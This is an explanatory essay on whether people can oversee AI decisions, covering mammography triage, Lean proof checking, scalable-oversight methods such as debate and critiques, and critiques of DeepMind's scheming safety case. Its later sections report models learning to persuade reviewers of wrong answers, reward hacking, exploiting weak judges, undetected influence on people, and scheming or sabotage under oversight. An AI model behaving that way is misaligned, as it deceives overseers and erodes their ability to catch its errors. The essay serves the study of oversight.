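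*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The counts of detected cancers, false alarms and readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

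| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, as it had in interim results from the first 80,000 women. Triage explains that reduction, but it can't explain the extra cancers, since a second reader normally finds a few that the first one misses. The scores and marks must have helped the radiologists find more cancers.

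The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, and the difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that raise the most concern about unnecessary treatment. Earlier detection is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the extra cancers, but longer follow-up is needed to confirm this.

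A radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI can identify cases that need one reader instead of two, but it didn't test leaving any case without a reader.

### Why the conditions were favourable

Transpara's scores separated the cases very well. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give a breakdown from the interim results:

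| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Only 7% of the examinations got a second reader, but these contained 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found. The radiologists also answered the same narrow question about the same kind of image in every case. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone.

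Screening programmes also eventually find out whether they were right. A biopsy can show whether a woman they call back has cancer, and a cancer registry reveals many of the cancers they missed. The benefits office has no comparable way to discover a wrong refusal if the claimant accepts it.

The trial used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and a threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibrating.

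A 44% cut in readings frees up less than 44% of a radiologist's day. Reading a screening mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (2026), which found that halving the readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload in Norway.

Using AI to reduce human readings can also increase the number of arbitrations, in which someone settles whether to call a woman back. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), replacing the second reader with AI halved the human readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at another. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by an estimated 36% and 44%, respectively. In the Swedish programme, by contrast, the share of cases that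 went to a consensus meeting barely changed.

### Confident errors skip the queue

In the interim results, leaving the examinations that scored 1 to 7 unread would spare a hospital short of radiologists three quarters of its cases and lose only 6 of the 244 cancers found. But those 244 are only the cancers that radiologists noticed, so the table leaves out any cancer that scored low and that a radiologist also missed.

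Interval cancers give some idea of what is missing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared the version of Transpara used in Sweden with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the old version. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, giving the top score to 44.5% of them compared with 45.0% before.

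Not all of these low scores were mistakes, because some interval cancers aren't visible at the earlier screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at that screening.

In the earlier example, the benefits software marked 100 of the day's files as uncertain, and 30 of its 40 errors were among them. If caseworkers review only the marked files, ten wrong decisions go out unreviewed every day. The office may also think that triage catches every error, because it never sees the errors in the unmarked files.

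The office therefore has to read a random sample of the unmarked files too. Thirty a day would take one caseworker a little over a day's work. After 20 working days, the office would have read 600 unmarked files and found six or seven errors, assuming its caseworkers recognised them all. Finding these errors would help very few of the 200 people affected in that time. But the office would learn that the software's confident answers are wrong about 1% of the time, and could look for a common cause or send more files to caseworkers. The office should mix the sampled files with marked ones so that caseworkers can't tell which are "safe" and read those less carefully.

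Even with its blind spot, triage can do better than reviewing everything, which left the office with 50 wrong decisions a day. If caseworkers read only the 100 marked files, and still catch half of the errors and overturn about 3% of the right recommendations, they correct 15 errors and introduce about two, leaving 27 wrong decisions a day. They might overturn more right recommendations because they know the files were marked as doubtful, but the office would still do better than the AI alone as long as they overturned fewer than 15 of the 70 right ones.

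### Checking the statement instead of the proof

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a core program called the *kernel* does the checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, people don't need to read it line by line, however long it is and whoever wrote it.

The company Axiom Math used Lean for the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, about 15,000 pages long, that the list of these groups is complete. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce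 a version with 43.1 million lines of Lean.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the formalization exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, as well as many trivial ones. The published argument for one theorem had a flaw, and Axiom's proof took another route. Human experts had relied on the published papers for decades.

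People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean using its type for natural numbers without noticing that the type includes zero. The formal statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

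Lean would at least reject any proof of that false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. (OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.)

For Axiom's theorem, the definitions that give the statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines. A person reading one line a minute could get through them in 93 hours, while the whole project would take about 718,000 hours. Yet in mid-November, the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to none of the infinite families. The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that a proof exists, presumably because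 a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

A checked proof also doesn't show that a separate argument in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI can change an argument's meaning while translating it into Lean. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written one. The formal proof can still establish the theorem, but a reader relying on the written argument has to check it separately.

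The kernel can have faults too. In July 2026, a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent checker, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by de Moura, Lean's creator. The developers fixed the fault within about an hour of the report. Lean now comes with several additional checkers, one of which has been proved consistent (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Mathematicians used that checker in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). Using several checkers works for the same reason as using several reviewers, and depends just as much on their having different faults.

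### Why few everyday decisions can be proved right

The benefits office could use a proof for part of its work. If the law sets an earnings limit, a programmer can state the rule formally and prove that the software never refuses a claim because of earnings when the recorded figure is below the limit. Unlike an audit, the proof would cover every possible claim, including one with a combination of circumstances that comes up once in a million.

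But the proof takes the recorded figure as given. If the AI has misread the payslip, the software will apply the rule correctly to the wrong number. Other rules cannot be stated formally at all. The office may excuse a late claim for a "good reason", and nobody can list in advance every reason that should count. A programmer could define it as the claimant spending at least two days in hospital, but the proof would then guarantee that the software follows a rule that wrongly turns away someone whose child was in hospital.

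Hiring and diagnosis have the same difficulty, because people disagree about what makes a good employee and a scan doesn't contain a formal definition of cancer. For an AI agent, a proof might establish that a program can't write outside a certain folder, but not that the changes inside it were the ones the user wanted, unless the user could specify them exactly.

### What each method guarantees

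If the office's claims doubled to 2,000 a day, its random sample could stay the same size. Triage at the same threshold would send caseworkers about 200 files instead of 100. A proof about the earnings rule would need no further human work until the rule or the software changed.

| | What it guarantees | Whom it protects | How human effort grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | An upper limit on the error rate, at a stated confidence and for auditors with a known catch rate | Claimants as a group; an individual only if the sample includes their file or the office traces a pattern to it | Hardly at all with volume, but with each group and period the office wants to make claims about |
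| Triage | Human attention for the cases that score above the threshold; no limit on errors below it without a random sample | People whose cases the score picks out, if the reviewer catches the error | In proportion to volume, but from a smaller base |
| Machine-checked proof | That the formal statement is true, provided the checker is sound | Everyone the statement covers, if it says what people meant and the recorded facts are right | With the length and difficulty of the definitions, not the number of cases |

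## Can people review work they could not do themselves?

People can sometimes review work they could not do themselves if they get something they can check, such as a quotation to look up. If they also get the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tend to repeat its mistakes.

More reviewers won't help if none of them can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose five people vote on whether an answer is right, and their errors are unrelated. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if the question is so misleading that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Audits have the same weakness, since finding no errors in 598 files is no evidence of accuracy if the auditors wouldn't recognise an error.

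### How models overtook the experts

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts designed to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could use the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

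Developers usually test models on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 was the first model to beat a group of recruited experts with doctorates. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists at least eleven models with scores above 93%.

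The experts' 65%, which people often compare with these scores, comes from the full set of questions. The Diamond subset includes only questions that both of the experts who checked them got right, so the true gap is unclear. OpenAI's comparison, which used the same questions for both sides, leaves little doubt that models are now ahead. A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong. An expert who reviewed all 198 answers would have to find those seven without overturning more than a few correct answers.

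### When is checking easier than producing?

In the United States, a court can rule against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but it must first check that the case meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested an assistant that assesses each requirement and cites the documents it used. The assistant reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%, with the largest gains on requirements that involved a lot of searching. Opening a cited page is much quicker than searching for it, as with the payslips in the benefits office.

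GPQA shows that checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Its questions are multiple choice, so people from other fields only had to recognise the right answer, yet they did little better than guessing. Recognising the right answer to a hard chemistry question takes much of the same knowledge as working it out.

The court reviewers could have done the whole job themselves, given time. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not assess unaided. The three best-known methods all try to turn a question that is too hard for the reviewer, like those in GPQA, into a task more like the one the court reviewers had.

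### Critiques

One model answers a question, the same model or another one lists possible flaws in the answer, and a person decides which ones are real. This method assumes that people can recognise a flaw that a model points out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

There is early evidence that AI critiques can help people review work. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code, and reviewers preferred its critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors.

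But critics can also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, and a reviewer who couldn't have written the code may be unable to tell an invented bug from a real one. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) adds that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Debate

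In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater invents a fact or leaves out one that hurts its case, the other gains by pointing this out, and the judge may only have to settle that point.

In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), models debated questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% when they answered without a debate. However, these judges lacked only the text, which the debaters could quote, and quotations can't give a reviewer years of training in a subject such as chemistry.

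Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to testing whether people can review work they could not do themselves. Non-experts read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, then chose between two statements. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

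The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The final scores of the two groups were only about 9 points apart, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The judges' confidence ratings were more useful. Among judges who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% were that confident. An organisation could accept the confident judgements and send the rest to someone else.

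Other tests with people have been less encouraging. Jain and colleagues tested a one-round debate, which didn't improve people's accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from an old OpenAI model. They got 55% right on their own and 71% after questioning the model, which would have scored 75% by itself. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but they were right more often than the other half when the model was wrong. Hearing both sides seems to make people defer less, which helps only if they can work out which answer is right.

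Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model is even riskier. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates did not significantly improve the accuracy of most AI judges, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%.

### Splitting the task

In *task decomposition*, a model breaks a question into smaller parts that people can check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and answer each part with a confidence level. People answered the parts where that confidence was below 80% and could overrule the model's answers to the others. The model then combined the answers.

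The method assumes that the model has split the question sensibly and that any errors are inside the parts, where a person can see them. Suppose the benefits office has one person check a claimant's rent and another check the tenancy agreement. Both may be in order, but neither person will notice that the landlord is the claimant's partner if checking for this isn't part of the task.

Xu and colleagues tried the method on the questions where the model was least confident. It raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that required finding facts, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very difficult exam questions. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers attribute this to the model splitting up the topic of a conversation, which didn't help people judge whether somebody in it was lying. The gains are uncertain because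 the results come from only 122 questions across all the tests.

### Should reviewers see the evidence or the verdict?

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied which kinds of AI assistance make people better judges. Their participants rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people working without it.

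On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, however, people did better than it did (71.3% against 60.5%). Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences, including these two:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
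|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

Search results and quotations were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This is probably because the AI found the quotations but didn't write them, so they could still be useful when its conclusion was wrong.

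The benefit didn't last. By a later round, the pool of raters had become more practised, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer improved their ratings of the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made their ratings worse. An organisation that finds a useful form of help therefore has to keep testing it. Fact-checking is a relatively favourable case for human review, because ordinary people can read a web page and see whether it supports a sentence.

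A broader study had worse results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including spotting dangerous plans by AI agents and detecting lies. Groups of three people working without AI help were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups and Claude often failed on different items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

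One form of help showed people up to three possible answers from the model, each with a short reason. Per 1,000 items, the results work out like this:

| | Items | People right without help | People right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Model wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Total | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Total accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected 56 fewer of the model's errors. An organisation that looked only at its reviewers' overall accuracy would miss this loss, which matters most if the reviewers are there to catch the AI's mistakes. Splitting the task into parts had a similar effect. People's accuracy on items the AI got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

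Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop. They deliberately chose tasks that are difficult for models, so AI errors were much more common than they would be in most workplaces. They recruited their raters online, and experts might have been better at rejecting the wrong answers.

### When models learn to convince the reviewer

Developers use people's ratings to train models as well as to check them. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on human approval made it no better at its tasks but better at persuading people it had done them correctly. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming tasks.

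Training removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss, so a reviewer's catch rate can fall even if the reviewer is as careful as before. A catch rate measured on last year's model may be higher than the rate for this year's.

Training with debate seems to be a partial remedy, since an opponent has a reason to expose a convincing mistake. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, compared with standard training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

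### Is a judge who needs AI help still independent?

A reviewer who can understand the evidence only through an AI's explanation has no independent access to that evidence. *Confirmation bias* calls this a "dependency trap": people want AI most where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that judgement to know whether the AI is reliable.

Reviewers may be able to rely on AI to find evidence and still judge it themselves. Jain and colleagues' results support this for quotations from the web. But the AI still chooses what to show, and a reviewer who doesn't know the field won't know what is missing. A second AI rewarded for exposing omissions could help, although models often miss the same things. Carro and colleagues' debaters were two copies of the same model, so if the model was wrong about a topic, both might have missed the error.

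Researchers can measure whether AI help lets people review work they could not do themselves. They choose questions that experts can answer but the reviewers can't, give the reviewers AI help, and have the experts mark the results. This is called *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between the reviewers' and the experts'. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a model did better than the model alone or people without it.

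*Confirmation bias* reanalysed their data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they had longer conversations with the model. Part of the gain may simply have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the reviewer knows.

Sandwiching also requires experts who know the answers. If no expert can assess the work, an organisation has to assume that a method which worked on easier problems will work on harder ones. Results from games between AI models are evidence against this assumption. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, every oversight method in one 2025 comparison, including debate, succeeded less often as the model being overseen became stronger.

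Jain and colleagues give two reasons to keep people involved even if AI becomes the better judge. People are the authority on what they want, and they shouldn't fully trust an AI judge that might be scheming. Both are good reasons, but neither removes the need to understand the work. A patient is the best judge of whether a longer life is worth constant nausea, but still needs to be told how likely each is. If that information comes only from an AI, an error can lead the patient to choose a treatment they wouldn't have wanted.

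### The challenge to DeepMind's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. Part of its argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to succeed.

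Six outside reviewers challenged this in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026). They objected that DeepMind didn't specify who would review the model's work, what authority they would have or how quickly they could intervene. They also doubted that ordinary oversight is so effective. Two earlier software failures caused serious damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

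Both were accidents, so they don't show how often reviewers would miss deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur may only need a harmful change that looks ordinary, and these cases show how much damage one such change can do.

Barrett and colleagues also argue that AI is harder to oversee than an employee. It can produce more than people can realistically read and may write code they can't fully understand. Many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's own tests, models influenced people's decisions without being detected in 35% to 56% of cases.

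Their most fundamental objection is that oversight can become circular. If AI helps write the monitoring software, safety tests and logs, a fault in the AI can weaken the tools people would use to find it. This is a realistic concern. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say in a report on research priorities from a conference in Singapore that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify the result.

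The outside reviewers don't claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have caused severe harm. They had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment. DeepMind had also already acknowledged several of the weaknesses. But the reviewers are right that the argument depends on an untested assumption about human reviewers. DeepMind could test it by planting harmful changes in code that its engineers review and counting how many they stop with and without their usual AI tools.
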